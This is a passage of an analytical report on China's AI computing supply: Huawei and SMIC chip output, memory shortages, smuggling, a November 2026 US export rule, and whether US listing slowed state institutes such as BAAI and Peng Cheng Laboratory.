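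SMIC's advanced production lines do not seem to be the tightest limit on Huawei's accelerators. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At the yields in the table, making the 1.07 million 950s would take fewer than 3,000 wafers a month. Even if half as many dies worked, the 950s would use only a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. The rest has to be shared between phone chips and other companies' accelerators.

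### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers data. Leading chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun producing it in quantity. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

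Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions on it took effect. Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. Based on the figures in the first table, about 42 percent of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 depends on foreign memory, whether stockpiled or smuggled. The chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory supply only 121,000 H100-equivalents, about half a percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenues.

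Huawei responded by designing the 950PR to work with slower memory. When an AI model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, rereading its parameters from memory each time. The 950PR suits the first step. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's, so it is less useful for producing the answer.

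### Links between chips and software

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910C chips, which together have about as much computing power as 290 H100s. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 chips matches about 180 H100s when built with B200s or B300s. Huawei's system is therefore more powerful, but it needs about five times as many chips and fills 16 racks.

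Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, is meant to join 8,192 chips. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot provide that for thousands of chips, so traffic between distant chips must pass through shared connections that may become congested. Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest communication between neighbouring chips, which is easier for some models than others. Huawei has not published measurements of how much any congestion slows the system.

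Software determines how much of this hardware does useful work. Huawei's toolkit for programming its chips, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI therefore thinks that counting chips in H100-equivalents understates the gap.

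It also expects the software to improve as Chinese laboratories use it, report faults and contribute fixes. Opponents of the controls expect this benefit from captive customers. The 950 shows some of it in its added circuits, which support Nvidia's style of programming. But Epoch AI says the process has barely begun and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

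*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how many of these chips are installed at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's researchers examined the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers could use. They found four buildings suited to AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chip models it was selling four months earlier.

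Three of the buildings appeared to be running, with about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. Together these chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The data centre with the most computing capacity in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7 percent of that capacity, or about 12 percent at the top of the range.

The difference in electricity is much smaller. Colossus 2 uses about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If Horinger's four buildings are equally large, Colossus 2 gets about three times as much computing from each megawatt. China's plentiful power helps, but it can't make up for its shortage of chips.

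Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger. But this compares single sites, and China's total depends on how many such sites it has and how much foreign hardware its companies use.

### Chips from elsewhere

China is not as far behind by that wider measure. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by the China analyst Dan Wang, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Wang's ratio compares the capacity the two countries have, while the ratio of 25 compares one year's production at two companies. Chinese firms still use Nvidia chips they bought legally in earlier years, and they have found other ways to get more.

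China also gets chips through smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If those chips did as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2, they would amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Older Nvidia models would provide less per megawatt, but even half that total would match Huawei's entire AI chip output in 2026.

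The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China, because many servers travel through third countries. Some of these are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price only AI servers reach. This is good evidence that the trade exists, but the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private data.

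Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that these centres supply about 30 percent of the companies' AI compute, as quoted in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented capacity would reach about one million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

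If both figures are right, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, 2.3 million of them in China. That is hard to reconcile with the smuggling estimate of 1.8 million. Huawei's sales plus even half of that estimate would account for nearly all of the 2.3 million, leaving almost no room for the chips Nvidia sold legally. Either the total is larger than these figures imply or fewer chips were smuggled than estimated.

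### The rule of 16 November 2026

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese company could avoid this by renting someone else's chips. A rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 16 November 2026 closed much of that gap. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, that it considers likely to pass chips on, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

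The rule also tightens requirements for foreign factories that make Chinese-designed chips and for the companies that package and test finished chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Certain transactions in advanced chips now need a licence, wherever they take place, if the Bureau has not approved the designer. That should make it harder to repeat what Huawei did at TSMC, because a shell company without approval could no longer pass as an ordinary customer.

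Some gaps remain. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

The rule probably makes listing matter less for a state institute. Until November, an unlisted institute could rent foreign chips freely, while a cloud company might have turned away a listed one. Now both need a licensed provider for any large amount of compute. Listing still makes a difference only for smaller rentals, which the rule does not seem to cover.

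### Signs of shortage

Tencent, which develops the Hunyuan models, responded within two days. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training the next models would probably take longer, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for data-centre expansion. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance.

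Both companies were still assessing the rule when they made these forecasts, and no one could yet have measured a delay. Executives also like to have something outside the company to blame if a product is late. But it's hard to see why both companies would tell investors they faced a problem if they expected to find other chips easily.

Chips were already in short supply before the rule. In September Huawei postponed selling its accelerators abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that by late November SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

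SMIC makes many kinds of chips, mostly with older processes, and its 98 percent figure doesn't separate the advanced lines from the rest. The waiting times are stronger evidence because they concern the product that laboratories want.

A queue also doesn't show how much of the shortage American controls caused. Demand for AI chips has grown everywhere, and high-bandwidth memory is so scarce that even Nvidia plans to put less of it in a future product. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, attributed the shortage at Chinese laboratories to a lack of capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have had more compute, but probably not as much as American ones.

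### Signs of substitution

Chinese chips have nonetheless replaced a good part of what Nvidia used to sell. Huang recalls that Nvidia once had nearly 95 percent of the Chinese AI chip market, and Sigrid Wang estimates that it had 55 percent in 2025. Chinese makers shared the other 45 percent with foreign suppliers such as AMD.

The best evidence that the chips are useful comes from DeepSeek. In December 2026 the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Live traffic is a harder test than a demonstration because paying customers notice when a service is slow or fails. DeepSeek also published its inference code, which other users of the chip can adopt.

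Answering users' questions is easier than training a model, though, and Huawei designed the 950PR for it. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on earlier Ascend hardware, and running V4.1 Flash does not show that training on the 950 would go better. DeepSeek can use domestic chips well but still cannot get enough of them, and is among the buyers waiting more than a year for new ones.

Smaller designers are also changing suppliers. Biren told a Chinese newspaper that it had replaced the foreign parts and services it needed, and that Chinese companies now make and package its chips. Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX described partnerships with domestic suppliers. All three were reassuring investors, and none gave figures for output or yield.

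After the Bureau announced the rule, shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, another designer, fell to their lowest level since the companies went public, before recovering slightly. If the rule had mainly sent these companies more customers, their shares should have risen, as suppliers' shares did in Liu, Ruan and Zheng's study of earlier listings. The difference is probably that this rule also threatens the designers' own production, and they gain little from extra orders if they can't find a factory to fill them.

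### How much of the shift Beijing caused

Chinese companies clearly have not switched to domestic chips out of preference, since they rent Nvidia chips abroad and someone in China is buying smuggled ones. But Beijing, as well as Washington, restricts their access to Nvidia chips.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China by replacing the presumption of denial for license applications with case-by-case review. Shipments of each product could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

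Beijing then urged companies to use Chinese accelerators and withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a 5 November Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, so these chips count as about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei needs about eight months to produce that much computing power.

Assuming Washington had licensed the shipment, Beijing caused this part of the shortage. Washington caused the loss of rented chips, which is larger if the Institute for Progress's figure of one million is right. Washington also prevents Nvidia from selling its best accelerators directly, and nobody can observe how many of them Chinese companies would have bought.

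The same division applies to Huawei's gains. When a company buys Ascends because Beijing kept out the H200s, the sale results from Chinese industrial policy, though earlier American sanctions may be part of the reason for that policy. When it buys them because Nvidia can't offer a B300, American restrictions are the immediate cause. Market shares combine both kinds of sale, and Nvidia's own decision in November to stop shipping the H200 will make them even harder to separate.

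US listing probably had little added effect on state institutes' access to accelerators in 2026, because listed and unlisted institutes both had to look mainly to Chinese suppliers. A licence under the January rule was available only if no separate restriction on the buyer prohibited the sale, so a listed institute such as BAAI could not count on the relaxation. Unlisted institutes should have gained an advantage from the rule, but Beijing was holding back imports, so they had little chance of getting an H200 either.

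### Who gets the scarce chips

Ho expects fierce competition for computing power inside China. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they invested early in domestic data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals. He does not discuss state institutes, and estimates of Huawei's chip output don't show whether institutes or companies get priority for chips.

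Huawei itself competes for Ascend chips. By August 2026 its Horinger campus had taken about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold by the end of March. An institute that can't buy Ascends may therefore be able to rent them from Huawei.

Order size also matters. ByteDance or Alibaba can use tens of thousands of accelerators, so giving either of them priority means making many other customers wait. An institute's order of 3,000 would take less than a day of Huawei's output, so Beijing could have it filled at once with hardly any delay to other customers. A long wait for an order that small would therefore have more to do with the institute's standing with officials, or its budget, than with the national shortage.

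## Computing and models at state institutes before and after listing

State institutes' own papers give some idea of how much compute they have, which national chip counts do not. In October 2025, seven months after the US listed it, BAAI published Emu3.5, a model that probably took the equivalent of at least 450 Nvidia H100s running for half a year to train. The listing clearly did not leave BAAI without compute, though it may have less than it would otherwise have had.

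A laboratory that says it trained a model on Chinese chips may be referring to pre-training or post-training. Pre-training uses most of the compute and teaches a model general patterns from a huge collection of text or images. Post-training is shorter and teaches the model to follow instructions or do a particular job. Inference is running the finished model for users. In June 2026 Chinese laboratories widely used domestic chips for inference, but no leading Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them, as Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*.

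### BAAI's models before and after March 2025

BAAI became famous for Wu Dao 2.0, which it announced in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2023 BAAI released Aquila, a series of general language models. By the time of the listing, it had published about 200 models, with nearly 600 million downloads in total, according to Chen.

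By then BAAI had stopped trying to build China's biggest language model. Its RoboBrain series helps robots understand what they see and plan what to do. BAAI published the first version in February 2025, a month before the listing. It built the model from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's free language model, and trained it further on servers with eight Nvidia A800s each, according to *RoboBrain* (2025). Nvidia had designed the A800 to satisfy the October 2022 chip controls, but Washington restricted it too a year later, so BAAI had lost the right to import more of them well before its own listing.

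| Date | BAAI model | Parameters | Starting point | Training chips named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | RoboBrain | About 7 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Nvidia A800 |
| May 2025 | RoboBrain-1.5-OS | 8.3 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | Nvidia A800, for the last stage |
| October 2025 | Emu3.5 | 34.1 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 | None |
| January 2026 | RoboBrain 2.5 | 8 billion | RoboBrain 2.0 and the Qwen3-VL design | Nvidia and Moore Threads |

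BAAI's releases did not slow down after the listing. It published RoboBrain-1.5-OS in May, within about two months of the listing, and *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) followed in July. The May model is weak evidence of the listing's effect, because BAAI ran the last stage of training on a single A800 server (*RoboOS*, 2025), and a listed institute may keep the machines it already has.

Emu3.5 is much better evidence because it needed so much compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a small piece of text or image. According to *Emu3.5* (2025), BAAI pre-trained 34.1 billion parameters on 13.8 trillion tokens:

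6 × 34.1 billion × 13.8 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

If training uses 40 percent of an H100's 990 teraflops, a fairly typical share, the whole run takes about 2 million H100-hours. BAAI built Emu3.5 from Qwen3, which Alibaba published at the end of April 2025, six months before Emu3.5 came out. Unless Alibaba shared Qwen3 early, BAAI must have done the work after its listing, with at least 450 H100s or about 1,400 A800s running day and night. It probably used more, because it also had to fit post-training into those six months.

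In its account of the pre-training, BAAI names the software, FlagScale, but not the chips. FlagScale runs on many makes of chip, so BAAI could have used Nvidia chips it already had, rented Nvidia chips, or used Chinese ones.

BAAI's Emu models grew, but its RoboBrain models seem to have shrunk. Emu3.5 has about four times as many parameters as Emu3 (2024). The largest RoboBrain 2.0 had 32 billion parameters, while the main RoboBrain 2.5 had 8 billion. In July 2026, a year after RoboBrain 2.0-32B was released, *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) still compared the largest version of its rival robot model with it, which suggests that BAAI had not replaced it with anything bigger. This could be a sign of scarce compute, but small models also suit robots better because robots have to react quickly.

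BAAI's research topics have changed since the Wu Dao years. At its conference in June 2026, it presented models for brain signals, drug discovery, robots and the physics of everyday scenes, along with an AI system that helps diagnose heart disease from scans. ITBear's *2026北京智源大会启幕* (2026) lists them but doesn't give their sizes or training hardware. BAAI presented no new general language model to compete with those of Alibaba or DeepSeek. The listing can't explain most of this change, since BAAI had started both the Emu and RoboBrain series before it was listed.

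BAAI's results have remained good in the fields it chose. In BAAI's own tests, Emu3.5 made and edited images about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google had released two months earlier.

### One model on two makes of chip

In January 2026 BAAI showed that it could train on Chinese chips. It trained RoboBrain 2.5 twice on the same 12.4 million examples, once on 512 Nvidia accelerators and once on 1,024 from Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) reports that the final loss, a measure of training error, differed by at most 0.62 percent between the two runs. Both versions averaged 75.82 on five tests of how well they judge positions in images.

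The Chinese chips produced an equally good model, but BAAI needed twice as many of them. The paper's table of training settings does not give the length of either run. Each Moore Threads chip was half as fast as an Nvidia chip if both runs took the same time, and a quarter as fast if the Chinese run took twice as long. A few settings also differed between the runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

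BAAI could still use 512 Nvidia accelerators ten months after its listing, so running out of Nvidia chips wasn't why it turned to Moore Threads. It presents the second run as proof that its software is ready for serious use on other companies' chips. That gave it a reason to make the run succeed, and perhaps to spend more engineering time on it than an ordinary project would get.

Both versions beat much larger American models on the five tests, where Gemini 3 Pro averaged 66.14 and GPT-5.2 averaged 49.33. Most of the lead over Gemini comes from one test, in which a model must find the same point in two views of a scene. Without it, the Nvidia-trained version leads Gemini by about 3 points instead of 10. The five tests also measure the skills that BAAI trained the model for, so the scores don't show that BAAI is level with Google or OpenAI in general.

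### FlagOS

BAAI's most important contribution to replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones is probably software. A model is made up of basic calculations called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and each make of chip needs its own fast version of every operator. Nvidia has written these for its own chips over many years through CUDA. A small Chinese chipmaker has to write hundreds itself and keep them working with PyTorch and other toolkits, which change every few months.

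FlagOS, which BAAI leads, is meant to let chipmakers share most of this work. It provides a common library of operators and a compiler that translates them for each chip. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, said in an interview with 高 (2026), *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, that a leading laboratory used to need a separate team for each make of chip it wanted its model to run on, sometimes stationed at the customer's or supplier's offices. With FlagOS, Lin said, a small team can adapt a model to 12 makes, and a chipmaker can connect its hardware to the main toolkits with one or two engineers in two or three weeks.

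FlagOS supported 18 chipmakers in June 2026 and 21 by October. According to a promotional article, *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), its library grew from 564 operators to 1,454 in one version, and operators ran about 27 percent faster on average across ten makes of chip. On Huawei's older Ascend 910B, the same update let one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, handle 2.04 times as much work.

These gains compare with FlagOS's or the chip's own earlier performance, so they don't show how close the chips come to Nvidia's. The same article reports more mixed results on a stricter test. In one quarter, an AI tool that BAAI uses to write operators produced 765 of them. Of these, 416 (54 percent) gave correct results on at least five Chinese chips and reached 80 percent of the speed of the chipmaker's own version.

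The benefits go well beyond BAAI. When Alibaba published its Qwen3.8 model in August 2026, FlagOS already supported it on nine makes of chip, eight of them Chinese, according to TMTPost's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配*. This support is probably worth far more to the chipmakers than BAAI's own orders.

The listing was probably not the main cause of this. *RoboOS*, from May 2025, already includes performance tests of FlagScale, the training part of FlagOS, and BAAI could hardly have built FlagScale in the two months after the listing. The country-wide controls had given every Chinese laboratory a reason to want such software since 2022. The listing may have led BAAI to put more people on the work, but only its budgets and staffing before and after March 2025 could show that.

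Lin told Gao that the main obstacle was no longer technical, and that many Chinese developers still use CUDA out of habit and don't know of an alternative. If Lin is right, four years of chip controls have not broken that habit.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Peng Cheng Laboratory used domestic chips long before Washington listed it in January 2025. In April 2021, 18 months before the country-wide chip controls, a team from Huawei, the laboratory and other institutions introduced PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters. The team had trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors.

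The laboratory's purpose helps explain the choice. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen founded it in 2018 to pool resources for other researchers and companies, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. It works with Huawei on a network that distributes computing power across China like a public utility. It built a language model, Pengcheng Mind, with MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch. If the laboratory does most of its training on Huawei's accelerators, listing it can't take away many American ones. American policy may still have influenced the choice indirectly, since Washington had cut off Huawei itself in 2019.

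Old domestic chips have drawbacks, as a small model from December 2025 shows. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Tsinghua University and Peng Cheng Laboratory trained the model, which has 2 billion parameters, on Ascend 910As. The report compares this chip to the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

The 910A can do fast arithmetic only in FP16, a 16-bit format that can't hold numbers above about 65,000. In a trial with a slightly larger model, some internal values passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens and kept growing. Training software normally multiplies the model's corrections by a large factor so that small ones aren't rounded to zero. As the values neared the limit, the software reduced this factor to avoid an overflow, and many corrections became too small for FP16 to represent. The model learned less accurately,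 and some runs failed.

Luo and colleagues solved the problem by adding steps that keep the model's internal values within bounds. Developers with newer chips mostly avoid it by using another 16-bit format with a much wider range. The finished model, Kaiyuan-2B, beats other models of its size whose makers publish all their data and methods. It comes close to Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba had released about 18 months earlier.

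Kaiyuan-2B shows that researchers at a well-connected state laboratory were still working around the limits of a six-year-old chip in late 2025. It is not a measure of everything the laboratory can do, because most of its authors work at Tsinghua and they set out to show what researchers with few resources could achieve.

### Institutes that Washington has apparently not listed

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the closest match for BAAI. It published *Intern-S1* (2025), a model for scientific work, in August 2025, and Intern-S1-Pro, a successor four times as large, in March 2026. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 22 billion for each token. The larger size reduced training efficiency by only about 20 percent, according to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026).

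The laboratory doesn't name its chips in its account of the training. It did part of the post-training in FP8, a number format the Ascend 910C doesn't support. That suggests the laboratory used recent Nvidia chips, though some newer Chinese chips also support FP8.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
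| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| Scientific reasoning (SciReasoner) | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |

According to the laboratory's own results, Intern-S1-Pro was close to the best American models of a few months earlier on general tests, except in programming. The large lead it reported on scientific tasks partly reflects the model's training data. For one set of biology tasks, for example, the laboratory trained the model on the dataset that accompanies the test, and the model scored 52.5 against 10.2 for GPT-5.2.

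The Institute of Automation has alternated between Chinese and American chips. Starting in 2021, it developed its best-known model, Zidong Taichu, on Huawei's technology. In September 2025 its researchers published two brain-inspired models, the larger with 76 billion parameters. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *SpikingBrain* that they trained both on hundreds of C550 accelerators from the Chinese designer MetaX, and that the training ran stably for weeks. Two of the paper's authors worked at MetaX, so the institute had the chipmaker's help.

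For the next version, in April 2026, the institute returned to Nvidia chips. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpikingBrain2.0* that training took under 7,000 hours on Nvidia A100s, or about nine days on 32 chips. Washington had restricted the A100 since October 2022. This training job was much smaller than the first, and perhaps the institute used whatever chips were available. Either way, training one model on Chinese chips doesn't mean an institute has switched to them permanently.

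Zhejiang Lab is a weaker comparison because it specialises in models for particular sciences, such as GeoGPT for the earth sciences, and has built them by adapting language models that companies had already published.

### iFlytek and Zhipu

iFlytek, which began with speech recognition, has been on the US Entity List since October 2019. In October 2026 it released Spark-X2.6, a model with 293 billion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time. People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026), a state media report, describes the model as developed entirely on domestic computing, with 10,000 Chinese accelerators to run it.

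iFlytek claims that the model is comparable with leading systems on several tests. But its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, also stressed that it does better in schools, hospitals and state companies than its test scores suggest, which he would have had less reason to say if the scores were outstanding. Seven years after its listing, then, iFlytek can build large models without American chips, but it does not seem to be among the leaders.

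Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and now calls itself Z.AI, was added to the list in January 2025. It immediately said that it had "all the core tech it needs" and that the listing would not significantly affect its business (Zhang 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). Zhipu's later record supports this claim, though a company that depends on investors would have made it whatever it expected. In August 2026, its GLM-5.3-Flash handled 23.2 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. That was about twice as many as the next model, from DeepSeek, but another service was offering GLM-5.3-Flash for free at the time, which will have attracted attention.

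Zhipu ran the whole test on Chinese chips and claimed that they cost about as much per token as Nvidia's, according to Yicai's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). It had not used a Chinese cluster for such heavy traffic before, so for the first 19 months after its listing it must have run its busiest services on other hardware, presumably Nvidia's. Zhipu did not name the Chinese chips, and its announcement covered inference but not training.

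### What it costs to train on domestic chips

Developers rarely say how much time or efficiency they lost by moving training away from Nvidia. The most useful figures are old. CodeGeeX is a model for writing computer code that researchers from Tsinghua and Zhipu trained on 1,536 Ascend 910s. It had 13 billion parameters and processed 850 billion tokens in two months, according to *CodeGeeX* (2023), which is enough to estimate how hard the chips were working:

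6 × 13 billion × 850 billion ≈ 6.6 × 10²² operations

That works out to an average of about 8 teraflops for each of the 1,536 Ascend chips over two months, less than 7 percent of the roughly 125-teraflop peak of Nvidia's comparable chip, the V100. Well-run training often reaches 30 to 50 percent of a chip's peak. The low average presumably includes the days when the system was down, and the researchers mention many unforeseen engineering problems because both the chip and its software were new.

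Later reports suggest that the problems have shrunk but haven't gone away. *MindVL* (2025), on training with Huawei's Ascend 910B, warns that programs written for Nvidia's chips can't use Huawei's hardware properly, and that simply adapting them leads to high costs and poor performance. The team therefore wrote separate training software for Ascend.

China Telecom, a state-owned company, is the best recent example. In December 2026 it released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters trained entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Together, these chips have a rated computing power equal to about 6,200 Nvidia H100s. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei had to change the model's design to suit the chip, which is good at large matrix calculations but slower at simpler ones. The changes raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent, according to another state media report, *China’s AI shifts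 to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The report doesn't give the original speed, so we can't compare the improved speed with Nvidia's.

| Model and chips | Disclosed cost or difficulty | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX, Ascend 910 | Two months on 1,536 chips | How much of that time the system was down |
| Kaiyuan-2B, Ascend 910A | Researchers had to redesign the model for FP16 | Time lost |
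| RoboBrain 2.5, Moore Threads | Twice as many chips as on Nvidia | Length of either run |
| Xing4.1-Preview, Ascend 910C | Engineers had to adapt the model to the chip | Speed compared with Nvidia |

Failures are probably much more common than this record suggests, because the published cases are mostly ones in which the developer eventually got the chips to work. DeepSeek's abandoned attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips became known through press reports, and a state institute in the same position would have little reason to publish a paper about it.

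An institute can start by post-training an existing model, which takes less computing power and doesn't require the chips needed to pre-train such a model itself. A team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, another research body in Guangdong, used 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Chinese media reports cited by People's Daily Online.

### Why state institutes might trail private companies anyway

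Private companies now train much larger models than BAAI does. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time, almost three times as many as the whole of Emu3.5. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Chi and Xu, about 50 times as many as BAAI used for the Moore Threads version of RoboBrain 2.5. (If LongCat-2.0 counts as a leading model, it overturns Shen's observation from the same month.)

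The listing probably doesn't explain most of this gap. In February 2025, before the US listed it, BAAI was already building on Alibaba's models, which suggests that Alibaba had overtaken it in pre-training by then. Alibaba can also afford much more hardware, so money explains the gap's size and timing better than the listing does.

Companies that aren't on the list have also run short of compute and moved to domestic chips. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and blamed a lack of computing power. ByteDance has pre-trained a series of open models on Chinese chips. If unlisted companies behave the same way as BAAI, the country-wide controls and Beijing's own policies are more likely causes than the listing.

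A change of mission also explains part of the record. BAAI spends some of its effort on software for other people's models, and Peng Cheng Laboratory's job has always included providing shared computing. Language model rankings don't measure this work. BAAI might have chosen robots and brain signals partly because it lacked the resources to compete in language models, but it would have faced that choice even if it had not been listed.

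The way China distributes its chips may also have held the institutes back. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan of the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology complaining in 2024 that a "battle of a hundred of models" had spread the country's compute too thinly. He wanted the state to concentrate it on a few large projects. American controls make this waste more harmful, but they did not create the competing models. Some institutes have also lost researchers to start-ups.

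Using other developers' models partly protects the institutes from sanctions. BAAI and the Institute of Automation both start from Alibaba's Qwen models, which spares them much of the computing needed for pre-training. Pan, Feng and colleagues estimate that their method needed less than 2 percent of the compute of training from scratch. Because the export rules exempt published material, BAAI is allowed to download even models that companies trained on Nvidia chips. This protection depends on companies continuing to release their best models for free.

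### Comparing two listed institutes with three unlisted ones

Comparing BAAI with Shanghai AI Laboratory gives a different answer depending on what one counts.

| Institute | Listed | Model and date | Parameters (used at a time) | Training chips named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | March 2025 | Emu3.5, October 2025 | 34 billion (all) | None |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, with Tsinghua | January 2025 | Kaiyuan-2B, December 2025 | 2 billion (all) | Ascend 910A |
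| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Apparently not | Intern-S1-Pro, March 2026 | 1 trillion (22 billion) | None |
| Institute of Automation | Apparently not | SpikingBrain-76B, September 2025 | 76 billion (12 billion) | MetaX C550 |

Shanghai's Intern-S1-Pro has about 30 times as many parameters as BAAI's Emu3.5, but Emu3.5 took about three and a half times as much computation to train. Intern-S1-Pro uses only 22 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 6 trillion tokens took about 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure leaves out post-training and the training of the earlier model that Intern-S1-Pro was built from, so the true difference is smaller, and Intern-S1-Pro may even have taken more computation than Emu3.5.

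With so few institutes, even a clear pattern would prove little. If the two listed institutes, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, were ranked with the three unlisted ones by progress since early 2025, there would be ten possible pairs for the bottom two places. The listed pair would therefore have a one in ten chance of finishing there even if listing made no difference. The actual record is much less clear than such a ranking would be.

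The institutes aren't separate enough for a clean comparison either. The first SpikingBrain paper has an author who belonged to both the Institute of Automation and BAAI, so BAAI, which is listed, shares people and possibly machines with an institute used as an unlisted comparison. BAAI also gives away FlagOS, and if its listing led it to improve the software, the unlisted institutes benefit too.

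The listing probably didn't stop BAAI from training a model as demanding as Emu3.5, but the evidence doesn't rule out a moderate loss. If BAAI had been free to buy every chip that Shanghai could, it might have trained a model twice as large or finished Emu3.5 three months earlier.

To find out, one would need to know how many hours of computing each institute used every year, on which makes of chip, whether it owned or rented them, and which projects it cancelled or cut back for lack of chips. BAAI has some reason to withhold this information, since a list of the Nvidia chips it still uses would help American officials find its suppliers.

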